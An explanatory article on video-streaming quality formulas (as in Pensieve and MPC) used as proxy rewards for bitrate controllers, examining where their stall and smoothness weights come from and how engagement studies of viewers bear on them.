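# Video-streaming quality formulas as rewards, and where they part from what viewers want

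## What is a streaming quality formula, and what does it stand in for?

A streaming quality formula scores a session of online video by adding points for picture quality and subtracting points for pauses and changes in quality. Engineers treat the total as a measure of how good the session was for the viewer. They use these formulas to compare video players, and many also design or train a player's software to maximise the score. The formula is then a proxy reward, a measurable score that a system maximises in place of the outcome people care about, which here is the viewer's satisfaction. It is usually hard to find out how well a proxy reward tracks the outcome it stands in for. Video streaming is easier to check than most cases because researchers have asked viewers to rate sessions, services log when each viewer leaves, and some experiments have randomly assigned viewers to different software.

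### How a stall comes about

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The bitrate is the number of bits that a second of video takes up, and a higher bitrate usually gives a better picture but a larger download. The set of available bitrates is called the bitrate ladder. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) uses a typical example, a 193-second clip in 48 chunks of about four seconds each, with a ladder of 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). The lowest version has 240 lines of picture and the highest has 1,440.

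The player first fetches a list of the versions, then requests chunks one by one. Before each request, software called the controller (in the literature, an adaptive bitrate or ABR algorithm) picks the version. It can base this choice on the speed of recent downloads and the state of the buffer, which holds video that has arrived but not yet played. It has to choose before the speed of the next download can be measured. Because the service cuts all versions at the same points, the player can change version at any chunk boundary without skipping part of the video.

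The buffer is easiest to measure in seconds of video. While a chunk downloads, playback uses up one second of buffer per second, and when the download finishes the buffer gains the length of the chunk. Write $B_k$ for the buffer at the moment of request $k$, $L$ for the chunk length, $R_k$ for the bitrate the controller picks and $C_k$ for the average download speed. Then

$$d_k = \frac{R_k L}{C_k}, \qquad T_k = \max(d_k - B_k,\ 0), \qquad B_{k+1} = \max(B_k - d_k,\ 0) + L$$

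Here $d_k$ is the download time and $T_k$ is the stall, also called rebuffering: a pause in playback because the buffer has run empty. A chunk cannot start playing until all of it has arrived, so if the download takes longer than the buffer lasts, the picture freezes for the difference. (A real player also waits before its next request when the buffer is full, which the equation leaves out.)

Suppose a viewer has 10 seconds of video in the buffer and a 3,000 kbps connection, and the controller has chosen the 2,850 kbps version. Each four-second chunk is 11,400 kilobits. After the first chunk, the connection drops to 1,500 kbps, but the controller keeps requesting the same version.

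| Chunk | Download speed | Buffer at request | Download time | Stall | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 kbps | 10.0 s | 3.8 s | none | 10.2 s |
| 2 | 1,500 kbps | 10.2 s | 7.6 s | none | 6.6 s |
| 3 | 1,500 kbps | 6.6 s | 7.6 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |

The buffer shrinks by 3.6 seconds during the second download, but the viewer notices nothing until the third download takes one second longer than the remaining buffer lasts, and playback stalls for that second. A fourth chunk at the same bitrate would cause a 3.6-second stall. If the controller had chosen the 1,200 kbps version of the third chunk, the download would have taken 3.2 seconds and playback would have continued without interruption, but at lower picture quality.

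### Why no controller can have everything

Two extreme policies show the conflict, with the connection held at 1,500 kbps. If the controller always takes the lowest version, each 300 kbps chunk arrives in 0.8 seconds, and the buffer gains 3.2 seconds each time until it is full. Playback never stalls and the quality never changes, but the viewer watches a 240-line picture on a connection that could comfortably carry 1,200 kbps. If the controller always takes the highest version, the picture is excellent and its quality is constant, but each 4,300 kbps chunk takes about 11.5 seconds to arrive. Once the starting buffer has run out, the viewer waits about 7.5 seconds for every four seconds of video, which makes a stall ratio (the share of session time spent stalled) of roughly 65%.

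One compromise is to always pick the highest bitrate the network can carry at that moment. On a connection whose speed varies, this avoids many of the stalls, but Mao and colleagues point out that picture quality then jumps up and down with the network. The available bitrates are also widely spaced. A steady 1,800 kbps connection is just too slow for the 1,850 kbps version. Stepping down to 1,200 leaves a third of the connection unused, while staying at 1,850 drains the buffer by about a ninth of a second per chunk. Starting from ten seconds of buffer, stalls would begin after about three and a half minutes, so staying at 1,850 suits a short clip but not a film.

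A quality formula combines such trade-offs into a single score. For each chunk, it adds points for picture quality, then subtracts points for every second of stall and for how much the quality changed from the previous chunk. This last term is the smoothness penalty. The score is the sum over the session, and the weights on the terms determine how much picture quality makes up for a second of stall.

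### The formula as a target

Many controllers work without such a formula. Rate-based ones take the highest bitrate below the predicted download speed, and buffer-based ones choose a bitrate based on how full the buffer is. Others try to maximize the score directly. One of these, MPC, which Mao and colleagues compared with their own method, forecasts the download speed, works out which versions of the next five chunks would earn the highest score, and repeats the calculation at every chunk.

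Pensieve, the system that Mao and colleagues built, makes its decisions using reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. In Pensieve, the state consists of recent download speeds and times, the sizes of the next chunk's versions, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. The action is the choice of version. The policy is a neural network that gives each version a probability, and the reward is the formula's score for the chunk.

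Nothing in this loop comes from a viewer. Training takes place in a simulator that tracks the buffer with the arithmetic above and gets through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. If the formula doesn't match what people like, the policy has nothing else to learn from. Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve on three versions of the formula because they knew that tastes differ, but each time the policy still learned only from a formula.

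### Network, score, rating, behaviour

People in the field use the word "quality" for several things. The oldest are network measurements such as download speed, delay and packet loss, traditionally called quality of service. Timmerer and Hoßfeld recount in *O QoE, Where Art Thou?* that the rival term quality of experience (QoE) emerged in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers grew dissatisfied with describing a service only from the network's side. The standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union now defines QoE as a user's "degree of delight or annoyance" (ITU-T, 2023), which replaced an earlier definition about "overall acceptability". Bitrate and stall time, which the player logs, are closer to the viewer than packet loss is, but they belong with the network measurements because they still describe what the service delivered.

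The formula's score is calculated from the logs, but it is easy to mistake for QoE because researchers commonly publish it under that name. ITU-T says that nobody should call objective indicators a measurement of QoE. They count as an estimate only when they feed an estimation model defined in advance, and that model needs data from people who reported their experience. By that standard, a weighted sum qualifies if somebody has fitted it to viewers' reports or checked it against them, but not if its weights were simply chosen by hand. *An application guide for the concept of QoE*, an ITU workshop abstract, criticizes many measurement products for using the term in senses that conflict with one another and mostly with the official definition too.

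The formula's picture-quality term may itself be a proxy. Bitrate is a rough guide, since a talking head needs fewer bits than a football match for the same quality, and some formulas replace it with a computed measure of the picture. SSIM, introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of a compressed picture with those of its source. VMAF, developed by Netflix with university partners, combines several such picture features using a statistical model trained on human ratings. *VMAF* (Li, 2019) presents the measure as suited to artefacts from compression and scaling, the kinds that a change of version brings. Both SSIM and VMAF score only the picture and do not account for stalls.

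Viewers' ratings are the most direct evidence of quality. Usually, people watch a session and grade it, often from 1 to 5, and the average over several viewers is the mean opinion score. ITU-T treats such tests as ultimately the only valid and reliable way to assess quality, because quality of experience (QoE) is internal to the user. Wang and colleagues said the same of still images, but added that the tests are slow and expensive. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards User-level QoE*, a study at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, that asking for ratings on a live service also spoils the viewing that the ratings are supposed to measure.

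Companies therefore look at engagement, meaning how long viewers watch, when they leave, and whether they come back. These data cost almost nothing and cover every viewer, but they also reflect many things besides streaming quality, above all how good the content is.

Whether a measure is a proxy or an outcome depends on how it is used. An operator who tunes a network for speed treats speed as a proxy for customer satisfaction. When a controller maximises a quality formula, the score is the proxy and the viewer's satisfaction is the outcome. Laboratory studies that check the formula use ratings as a stand-in for satisfaction, and companies that compare controllers on live traffic use engagement. Neither is the same as satisfaction, because a volunteer grading a clip did not choose to watch it, and a commuter may close a video because the train has arrived. For a business that depends on viewing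 time, however, watch time may itself be the outcome, regardless of how viewers feel.

*DIGITWISE* (2025), a study that models the engagement of individual viewers, observes that designers of controllers rarely consider how viewers differ in sensitivity, and so implicitly assume that everyone reacts alike.

A controller can score higher on a quality formula without detectably increasing watch time, as a five-day experiment at Kuaishou showed. Jia and colleagues compared the platform's existing controller with two variants, one tuned for picture quality and one for fewer stalls. Each variant improved what it was tuned for, but the three controllers differed by only about 0.5% in video quality and at most 2% in stall time. The stall-averse variant scored highest on the quality formula. Each controller led in watch time at some point during the five days, and the differences were not statistically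 significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that such formulas are becoming less useful for distinguishing between good controllers. A more cautious reading is that any effect on watch time may have been too small to detect, since over 90% of Kuaishou's users see no stalls on a given day and stall time differed by at most 2%.

### Three tests of a proxy

"Does the formula work?" can mean three things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it settled the others.

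The weakest is correlation, meaning that better scores go with better outcomes among sessions as they happen to occur. The formula's ingredients do reasonably well on this test. Jia and colleagues examined the exit rate, the probability that a viewer leaves during a given chunk, across 1.5 million playbacks. It was higher at low picture quality, in sessions with quality changes, and after stalls. The difference in exit rate was roughly a thousandth for picture quality, up to about a hundredth for quality changes, and around a tenth for stalls, with a maximum near 0.3.

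Intervention is a stricter test, which a formula passes only if changing its score, with everything else held fixed, changes the outcome. Logs cannot settle this, because stalls and quality changes happen to people on bad connections, who may differ in other ways (they may be on a bus and about to get off). The Kuaishou figures suggest this problem. Exits were more frequent after quality went up as well as after it went down, and the two rates differed much less from each other than from the rate in sessions with no change. Perhaps viewers dislike any change, even an improvement. It seems at least as likely that a quality change is partly a sign of an unstable connection, in which case a controller that suppressed the changes would gain less than the correlation suggests. Telling these explanations apart requires assigning quality changes at random.

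The third test, maximisation, is whether the outcome improves when a system drives the score as high as it can. A proxy can pass the other two tests and fail this one, because maximising favours whatever scores highest, including cases where the score is high because the measure is wrong. This failure is often discussed under the name of Goodhart's law. Netflix encountered it with VMAF, which is used to choose the resolution for encoding a film at a given bitrate by taking the one that scores highest. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VMAF v1* that the old version tended to favour too high a resolution at low bitrates, accepting compression artefacts that could be visually annoying, because one of its components was not sensitive enough to defects such as blockiness. Processing such as sharpening can also raise the score, which distorts comparisons between encoders, so VMAF's developers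 added a "No Enhancement Gain" mode in 2020.

How hard the system maximises the formula also matters. Picking the best scorer out of three similar controllers, as in the Kuaishou experiment, involves very little optimisation. Training a neural network to maximise the formula over many hours of simulated video involves far more, which gives a weakness that never appeared in the logs many more chances to show up in the policy.

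## Where do the formula's terms and weights come from?

The formulas that researchers most often use as rewards go back to the paper that introduced MPC, the controller that plans several chunks ahead. Such a planner needs a score to maximise. Yin, Jindal and colleagues (2015), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Adaptive Video Streaming over HTTP*, defined one for a session of $K$ chunks:

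$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q(R_k) - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| q(R_{k+1}) - q(R_k) \right| - \mu \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k - \mu_s T_s$$

As before, $R_k$ is the bitrate of chunk $k$ and $T_k$ is the stall that its download causes. The function $q$ turns a bitrate into points for picture quality. By default it returns the bitrate in kbps, so a chunk at 1,000 kbps earns 1,000 points. The second sum is the smoothness penalty, with weight $\lambda$, and the third is total stall time, with weight $\mu$. The last term is the start-up delay $T_s$, the wait between pressing play and seeing the first picture, with weight $\mu_s$.

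The default weights are 1 for quality changes and 3,000 for each second of stall or start-up delay. Yin and colleagues explain that, with a weight of 3,000, one second of stall lowers the score as much as cutting the bitrate of one chunk by 3,000 kbps. They did not fit the weights to data from viewers, so viewers may or may not accept this exchange. They offered the formula as a flexible model of preferences, in which a larger $\mu$ describes someone who minds stalls more and a larger $\lambda$ someone who minds quality changes more. They also compared algorithms under three settings of the weights. The gaps between the algorithms changed with the setting, so a claim that one algorithm beat another by a certain margin holds only for a particular choice of weights.

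### Pensieve's three versions

Two years later Mao and colleagues adapted this sum for Pensieve. Their printed formula has no start-up term and fixes the smoothness weight at 1. That left only the function $q$ and the stall weight $\mu$ to choose, and they chose three such pairs.

The linear version, which Mao and colleagues credit to MPC, uses the bitrate itself, now in megabits per second (Mbps), with a stall weight of 4.3. The logarithmic version uses $q(R) = \ln(R/R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest bitrate on the ladder, and a stall weight of 2.66. They credit this quality function to BOLA, a buffer-based controller, and use it for viewers who notice less and less improvement as bitrates rise. Every doubling of the bitrate adds the same 0.69 points, whether from 0.5 to 1 Mbps or from 2 to 4. The high-definition version is for people who strongly prefer HD video. It takes quality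 values from a table instead of an equation, and its stall weight is 8.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | High-definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk at 0.3 Mbps | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chunk at 0.75 Mbps | 0.75 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Chunk at 1.2 Mbps | 1.2 | 1.39 | 3 |
| Chunk at 1.85 Mbps | 1.85 | 1.82 | 12 |
| Chunk at 2.85 Mbps | 2.85 | 2.25 | 15 |
| Chunk at 4.3 Mbps | 4.3 | 2.66 | 20 |
| One second of stall | −4.3 | −2.66 | −8 |

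The step from 1.2 to 1.85 Mbps, where HD begins, adds 0.65 points in the linear version, 0.43 in the logarithmic version and 9 in the high-definition version. Those 9 points are almost half of the high-definition version's range, so a viewer stuck just below the step would score nearly as low as one watching at the lowest bitrate.

### Where 4.3 probably comes from

The bottom two rows of the table suggest a reason for the odd-looking stall weights, which seem to be set so that one second of stall cancels one chunk at the top bitrate. The penalty for a second of stall equals the reward for such a chunk in both the linear version and the logarithmic version, where $\ln(4300/300) = 2.66$. The two were also equal in 2015, when the highest bitrate in Yin and colleagues' ladder was 3,000 kbps and the stall weight was 3,000.

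This is an inference from the numbers, and the high-definition version doesn't fit the pattern, since its top value is 20 and its stall weight is 8. But the three-digit match in the logarithmic case is unlikely to be chance, and the more recent *SABR* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also fits. It tested controllers with the linear formula on two ladders, setting the stall weight to 4.3 on Pensieve's ladder and to 40 on a ladder for faster networks, which runs from 1,000 to 40,000 kbps.

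If this is the rule, the penalty for a stall depends on which versions the service stores. For someone watching at 2.85 Mbps on the first ladder, a one-second stall cancels the picture-quality points from about six seconds of viewing. For someone watching a similar picture at 2.5 Mbps on the faster ladder, the same stall subtracts 40 points, as many as the picture adds in 64 seconds. The second viewer may never receive a chunk at 40 Mbps, but including that bitrate in the ladder makes the stall penalty about nine times as large.

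Some rescaling is hard to avoid with a linear formula. Had Luo and colleagues kept 4.3 on the faster ladder, a full second of stall would have subtracted only about a tenth of what a single top chunk adds, and a controller could have stalled often without lowering its score much. People with very fast connections may also expect fewer interruptions, though Luo and colleagues do not justify the weight that way. Much of the difficulty comes from measuring picture quality in megabits. In logarithmic form, the top of the faster ladder is worth $\ln(40) = 3.69$, so the same rule would raise the stall weight from 2.66 by less than 40%.

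### Two sessions under three formulas

Two example sessions show how much the choice of version matters. Each has ten four-second chunks from Pensieve's bitrate ladder. Session A plays at 1.85 Mbps and never stalls. Session B plays at 4.3 Mbps but stalls once for four seconds, about 9% of the session. Neither changes quality, so the smoothness penalty is zero in both.

| Formula | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score | Stall length at which A and B tie |
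|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18.5 | 43.0 − 17.2 = 25.8 | B | 5.7 s |
| Logarithmic | 18.2 | 26.6 − 10.6 = 16.0 | A | 3.2 s |
| High-definition | 120 | 200 − 32 = 168 | B | 10 s |

The sharper picture is worth the interruption under the linear formula but not under the logarithmic one. In the high-definition version, B would stay ahead until the freeze approached ten seconds, a fifth of the session. Each version may describe some real person's preferences, but the designer has to pick one, and a controller trained on the linear version will learn to take risks that one trained on the logarithmic version learns to avoid.

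The choice of formula also affects how large a controller's advantage looks. Mao and colleagues found that, on recordings of American broadband speeds, Pensieve scored 15.5% higher than a cautious variant of MPC under the linear formula, 18.9% higher under the logarithmic one and 24.6% higher under the high-definition one. These percentages are hard to compare because each scale's zero point is arbitrary. For example, subtracting one point from every entry in the high-definition table would widen the percentage gap without changing how controllers rank on a given video.

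### What the sum takes for granted

All three versions share the same structure, and changing the weights does not remove its assumptions.

The formula includes stall time only as a total. In the linear version, the four-second freeze in session B lowers the score by 17.2 points, and it would do so whether it came during the opening titles or just before a penalty kick. Eight half-second freezes would lower the score by the same amount. The tenth second of a long stall lowers it as much as the first. If people mind being interrupted more than they mind waiting, or give up after some point, no value of $\mu$ can account for this.

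A less obvious assumption is that the weights suit the chunk length. The formula adds points for picture quality per chunk but subtracts points for stalls per second. Suppose the service cuts the videos in sessions A and B into two-second chunks and changes nothing else. Each session now has 20 chunks, so the points for picture quality double while the stall penalty stays the same. The logarithmic scores become 36.4 for A and 42.6 for B, so the ranking flips, although both viewers see the same thing as before. To keep the original trade-off, the designer would have to double the stall weight.

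The smoothness penalty is the same for a rise in quality as for a fall of the same size. With a weight of 1, the penalty cancels the gain in the first chunk after a rise, so the score benefits only from the second chunk onward. After a fall, the score drops for both the lower quality and the penalty.

Alt, Ballard and colleagues (2019), in *CBA*, penalised only falls, because they did not want to punish their controller for trying for higher quality when there was no risk of a stall. The change is smaller than it looks if one considers a whole session. Write $U$ for the sum of all rises in quality and $D$ for the sum of all falls. Their difference is the gap between the last chunk and the first, so

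$$U + D = 2D + q(R_K) - q(R_1)$$

A penalty of weight 1 on all changes in quality is the same as a penalty of weight 2 on falls alone, apart from a term that depends only on the first and last chunks. For a controller that plans over the whole session, halving the smoothness weight would therefore have nearly the same effect as removing the penalty on rises.

The difference matters for Alt and colleagues' controller because it is a contextual bandit, a learner that judges each choice by its immediate reward. With a penalty of weight 1 on all changes, moving to a better version earns no extra immediate reward, so the reward doesn't favour switching up. The case for penalising only drops in quality is therefore partly about how the software learns. The Kuaishou logs did not settle the separate question of whether viewers dislike improvements.

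*BRAVR* (2026), a controller for virtual-reality video over Wi-Fi, has another asymmetric penalty, which applies when bitrate falls in good network conditions or rises in bad ones. The viewer doesn't know the state of the network, so a term like this steers the learner towards sensible decisions but measures little of how a given change feels.

The last assumption, which *DIGITWISE* also points out, is that all viewers share the same weights. Although the formula has three versions, a controller trained on one of them applies that version to every viewer. *Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* (2025), on short-video feeds, uses the same weighted sum, calls it widely adopted, and notes that different users may need different weights. A footnote adds that some would call the score quality of service, since some definitions of QoE include only measures of perception.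 The ITU objects to calling such a score QoE on similar grounds.

### How the constants spread

Some researchers have since fitted the weights to viewers' ratings or tuned them on live services using viewers' behaviour, but many others have kept Pensieve's numbers. In *PPO-ABR*, Naresh, Saxena and Gupta (2023) trained a controller with a newer learning algorithm and scored it with stall weights of 4.3 and 2.66. They used this formulation because it is common in earlier work, and they mention that others exist. Luo and colleagues likewise cite consistency with prior work.

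There is good reason for papers to use the same weights. If each group chose its own, readers could not tell whether a new controller was better or merely had an easier formula, and Yin and colleagues' experiment with three settings shows that the weights do affect comparisons. Shared weights solve that problem whether or not 4.3 describes any viewer well, but the more papers use the number, the more it looks like an established fact about viewers.

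Details can also get lost when one paper reuses another's weights. *Real-Time MPC for Adaptive Video Streaming* (Racanelli, Manfredi and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers using weights of 4.3 and 1, and credited both to Yin and colleagues, whose stall weight was 3,000 (or 3, with bitrates in Mbps). As printed, the 4.3 multiplies the smoothness penalty and the 1 multiplies stall time, probably because two symbols were swapped in the text. Taken literally, these settings would penalize a one-second stall less than a bitrate drop of a quarter of a megabit per second.

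The controller that Racanelli and colleagues built maximises a different formula from the one they judge it by. Its formula has an additional penalty for frequent changes over the last few chunks, and they found its weights with Optuna, a program that searches for settings that maximise a given score. The resulting weights were 2.48 for changes between neighbouring chunks, 7.21 for the additional penalty and only 0.33 for each second of stall. The 0.33 was chosen because it makes this controller perform well, not because viewers hardly mind stalls, and the controller did keep its stall penalty low in the tests. The same kind of formula can thus be used to describe what viewers want or to guide a controller, and a weight that is sensible for one purpose can be absurd for the other.

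Weights set by hand can favour a controller that stalls often. Alt and colleagues used two settings to weight picture quality, drops in quality and stalls. The first, 6, 2 and 2, was meant to favour bitrate without allowing much stalling, and the second, 1, 1 and 3, was meant to avoid stalls. They explicitly left matching the weights to opinion scores outside the scope of their work. If bitrates are in Mbps, as they list them, and stalls are in seconds, a two-second chunk at their top bitrate of 3.5 Mbps earns 21 points under the first setting, enough to offset the penalty for a stall of ten and a half seconds. In their test on a small emulated network, the controller with the highest total score had a stall ratio of 17.6%, compared with 8.4% for BOLA. Some of the stalls came from the way the experimental network handled congestion, but these weights also penalised stalling only lightly.

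Others kept the structure and replaced the quality function. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Pensieve's bitrate ladder with $q(b) = \ln(\alpha + b) - \beta/b$, where $b$ is the bitrate and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The logarithm is meant to reflect human vision, and they describe the second term as a penalty for problems at excessively high bitrates. But for any positive $\beta$, the penalty is largest at low bitrates and shrinks towards zero as the bitrate rises, so it mainly lowers the quality score of low-bitrate video.

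Applications outside ordinary video have needed new weights, which their designers justify in very different ways. *Training-Free Adaptive 360-degree Video Streaming via Semantic Potential Fields* (2026) deals with people who steer a machine remotely by watching panoramic video. Its quality function is logarithmic and gives a chunk at most about 3.5, while each second of stall subtracts 10, nearly three times as much. The paper justifies the large penalty by the severity of an interruption for someone who is steering, which is plausible. It also says the penalty follows the ratio in Yin and colleagues' paper, but there a second of stall subtracted only as much as one top-quality chunk added. For the logarithm, it cites the Weber–Fechner law, which states that the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. Bitrate is not a physical stimulus, so the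 law supports the choice only by analogy.

*DIA* (2026), a controller for cloud gaming, which streams the picture of a game running on a remote server, uses four weights in its formula: 2, −4, −0.2 and −1. Its designers found them by trial, aiming to keep the terms at comparable sizes. They also capped each penalty at 1 before weighting, to make training stable. Both choices help a neural network learn, but the cap means that once stalling reaches the limit, the penalty stops growing. Further stalling presumably still bothers the player.

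The original constants are still in use. Whenever the service encounters a new kind of network, *ReForge* (2026) has a large language model rewrite the rules that select among existing controllers. It accepts a rewrite only if the simulated score does not drop on any network served so far. That score comes from the linear formula on Pensieve's bitrate ladder, with weights of 1 for quality, 1 for changes and 4.3 for stalls. Start-up delay carries no penalty, because the first chunk always downloads at the lowest bitrate and does not count towards the score. The rewrites raised the average score per chunk over nine sets of network recordings from 1.43 to 1.79, where perfect knowledge of the future would have given 2.12.

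The simulator in *ReForge* runs 8,192 sessions, or more than 400 hours of video, in about half a second. That is thousands of times faster than Pensieve's simulator in 2017, but the score still uses the same stall penalty of 4.3.

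## What do viewers do when bitrate, stalls and switching change?

Two large studies of how long people watch had already been published when Yin and colleagues chose a stall weight of 3,000 in 2015. Both used logs from software inside the video player, which records every stall and when the viewer leaves. The logs cover millions of people watching videos they had chosen, but these viewers were not randomly assigned to good or bad quality.

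In *Understanding the Impact of Video Quality on User Engagement*, Dobrian, Awan and colleagues (2011) analysed more than 2 million views by over a million people, recorded by the monitoring company Conviva in autumn 2010. They sorted the videos into live streams, long on-demand videos of 35 to 60 minutes (often television episodes) and clips of two to five minutes, and studied two services for each type. For each view they looked at play time and up to five measures of quality: start-up delay, stall ratio, stalls per minute, average bitrate and rendering quality. Rendering quality is the frames per second the player draws as a share of those in the video.

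### Stalling and play time in two million views

Dobrian and colleagues grouped each video's views by stall ratio, with one bin per percentage point, and averaged the play time in each bin. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation across the bins, which is the share of bin pairs in which the bin with more stalling has the longer play time, minus the share in which it has the shorter one. A value of −1 means that play time falls from each bin to the next as stalling increases, and −0.67 means that it falls in about five pairs out of six. They did the same for the other measures. The table gives the median over each service's videos, with the two services always in the same order.

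| Content | Stall ratio | Start-up delay | Rendering quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long on-demand | −0.61 and −0.67 | −0.17 and −0.23 | 0.38 and 0.41 |
| Live | −0.67 and −0.81 | −0.36 and −0.49 | −0.09 and −0.16 |
| Short on-demand | −0.38 and −0.53 | 0.12 and 0.06 | 0.33 and 0.34 |

Stall ratio had the strongest correlation for every type of content, and the link was strongest for live streams. A live player keeps only a small buffer so that the picture stays current, which leaves it little time to react when the network slows. Stalls lasted an average of seven seconds in live streams and three in long on-demand videos.

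These coefficients give a nearly empty bin as much weight as a crowded one. On one of the long-video services, only 7% of views stalled for more than a tenth of the session, yet those views supply up to 90 of the 100 bins. Dobrian and colleagues binned the views because many people with excellent quality left almost at once, probably from lack of interest in the video, and this biased the correlation across individual views. Binning is a fair way to look for an effect of quality, but the result does not measure how well stalling predicts what any one person will do.

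For that, Dobrian and colleagues used relative information gain:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of play time, or how uncertain it is before we know anything about the view, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the quality measure $X$. The gain is 0 if $X$ is useless for prediction and 1 if it determines play time exactly. Stall ratio had a low gain because most views fell in the bin from 0 to 1%, where play time was as uncertain as in the data as a whole. Knowing the stall ratio helps mainly with the few views that stalled badly.

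The researchers fitted straight lines only between 0 and 10% stalling, where the relationship looked linear. Each extra percentage point of stalling was associated with about one minute less viewing for long on-demand videos, two minutes less for live streams and almost no change for short clips. For one of the last matches of the 2010 World Cup, the drop was 3.77 minutes. One percent of a 90-minute match is 54 seconds, so viewing time fell by about four times the length of the interruption. The line cannot hold much beyond 10%, because it would predict zero viewing before stalling reached 24%, even for someone who would otherwise have watched the whole match.

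### Where the logs mislead

In one long video that Dobrian and colleagues plotted, play time peaked at 800 to 1,000 kbps and was lower between 1,000 and 1,600 kbps, though it should rise with bitrate if people prefer a sharper picture. They noticed this pattern because average bitrate had the weakest correlation with play time but the second-highest information gain, which can happen when a relationship rises and then falls.

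Average bitrates above 1,000 kbps mostly came from players that had switched versions after the network got worse and the buffer ran low. (A session spent half at 800 and half at 1,600 kbps averages 1,200, even if no 1,200 kbps version exists.) People left those sessions early because of the stalls, so the average bitrate was associated with leaving early but didn't cause it. The poor network is a confounder, something that affects both the quality measure and the viewing and so creates or distorts a relationship between them.

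Play time for the World Cup match had a similar peak at about 1,200 kbps. Dobrian and colleagues explain that most home connections could not sustain a higher bitrate, so the player stalled and switched to a lower one. In that case, a high bitrate shortened viewing by causing stalls, which a quality formula already subtracts separately. The formula's picture-quality term should reflect the effect of a sharper picture with stalling held constant, which a plot of play time against bitrate cannot show.

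In live streams, people tended to watch for longer when rendering quality was lower, meaning that their players drew fewer frames. Many of these views had almost no stalls, so network problems did not explain the low frame rates. Dobrian and colleagues suspected that people were listening to sports commentary with the video in a hidden window, and tested this by minimising the browser. The player cut its frame rate to about 20% of normal to save processing power, and play time in the logs also peaked at 20%. A service that relied on the correlation alone could have wrongly concluded that sports viewers prefer low frame rates.

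They left out quality switching for two reasons. First, most sessions had at most two switches. If a session has exactly one, its switching rate is one divided by the play time, so a long session has a low rate whatever the viewer thinks of switching. This alone would make switching rate and play time negatively correlated. Second, only two of their datasets recorded switching, and they did not want to generalise from the controllers those two services used.

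A milder form of this problem may affect stall ratio, which also has session time in its denominator. Suppose two people each have one six-second stall at the beginning. One leaves after a minute of video, for a stall ratio of 9%, while the other watches for 40 minutes, for a ratio of 0.25%. Short sessions therefore tend to fall in the high-ratio bins even if nobody left because of a stall. Dobrian and colleagues say the problem they found with switching does not affect the rate of stalls, but they do not discuss whether it affects stall ratio, and part of the −0.67 may come from the way the ratio is calculated.

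Interest in the video is another confounder, and it can hide the effect of poor quality. When Dobrian and colleagues added up each person's viewing over a week, they found that people with start-up delays of up to 15 seconds had watched more videos than people whose videos started almost immediately. The researchers suggest that many visitors with excellent quality sampled one video and never returned, whereas people who wanted to see something put up with the wait.

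Three of the same researchers later joined a project to predict engagement despite these problems. Balachandran, Sekar and colleagues (2013), in *Developing a Predictive Model of Quality of Experience for Internet Video*, used decision trees, which can fit a relationship that rises and then falls. They treated the type of video, the device and the viewer's connection as confounders and built them into the model. A service can use such a model to predict which sessions are likely to end early, but changing one of the model's inputs would not necessarily keep the viewer watching. For example, the model may correctly predict a short session from a low bitrate on a poor connection, where raising the bitrate would only cause a stall.

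### Comparing viewers who are alike

Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013), in *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, tried to get closer to cause and effect. They had ten days of logs from Akamai, a company that delivers video for publishers, covering 23 million on-demand views by 6.7 million people. They thought that deliberately degrading people's video would raise legal and ethical problems, so they ran quasi-experiments, which imitate a randomised trial using data that already exist. For stalls, the procedure was:

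1. Take a view in which stalls added up to at least 1% of the video's length, and note the point in the video at which they reached that total.
2. Pick at random another view of the same video, by someone in the same country with the same type of connection (mobile, DSL, cable or fibre), that had reached the same point without stalling.
3. Subtract the play time of the stalled view from that of its partner, as a percentage of the video's length.
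4. Average the differences over all pairs.

Matching viewers on the video removes differences in how gripping the video is. Requiring partners to have reached the same point removes another bias. Someone who leaves after ten seconds has had little time to experience a stall, so without this rule many of the stall-free partners would be people who had barely started watching.

On average, the stalled views played 5.02% less of the video. If stalls made no difference, the stalled viewer would have watched longer in about half of the pairs with unequal play times, but the actual imbalance was far too large to be chance. Sitaraman's slides on the study, *Video Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, also list results for higher thresholds. The table converts the results into times for a 40-minute video.

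| Stalling of at least | In a 40-minute video | Less of the video played | In a 40-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 s | 5.0% | 2.0 min |
| 2% | 48 s | 5.5% | 2.2 min |
| 3% | 72 s | 5.7% | 2.3 min |
| 4% | 96 s | 6.7% | 2.7 min |
| 5% | 120 s | 6.3% | 2.5 min |
| 6% | 144 s | 7.4% | 3.0 min |
| 7% | 168 s | 7.5% | 3.0 min |

The threshold rises sevenfold, but the lost viewing rises by only half. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the first interruption causes most of the harm, and that a formula is wrong to subtract the same number of points for every second of stalling. The groups overlap, since a view with 8% stalling counts in every row. The viewers still watching when stalls reach 7% are also the more patient ones, because the impatient have already left. The viewers they are paired with were not filtered this way, so the comparison probably understates the harm of long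 stalls.

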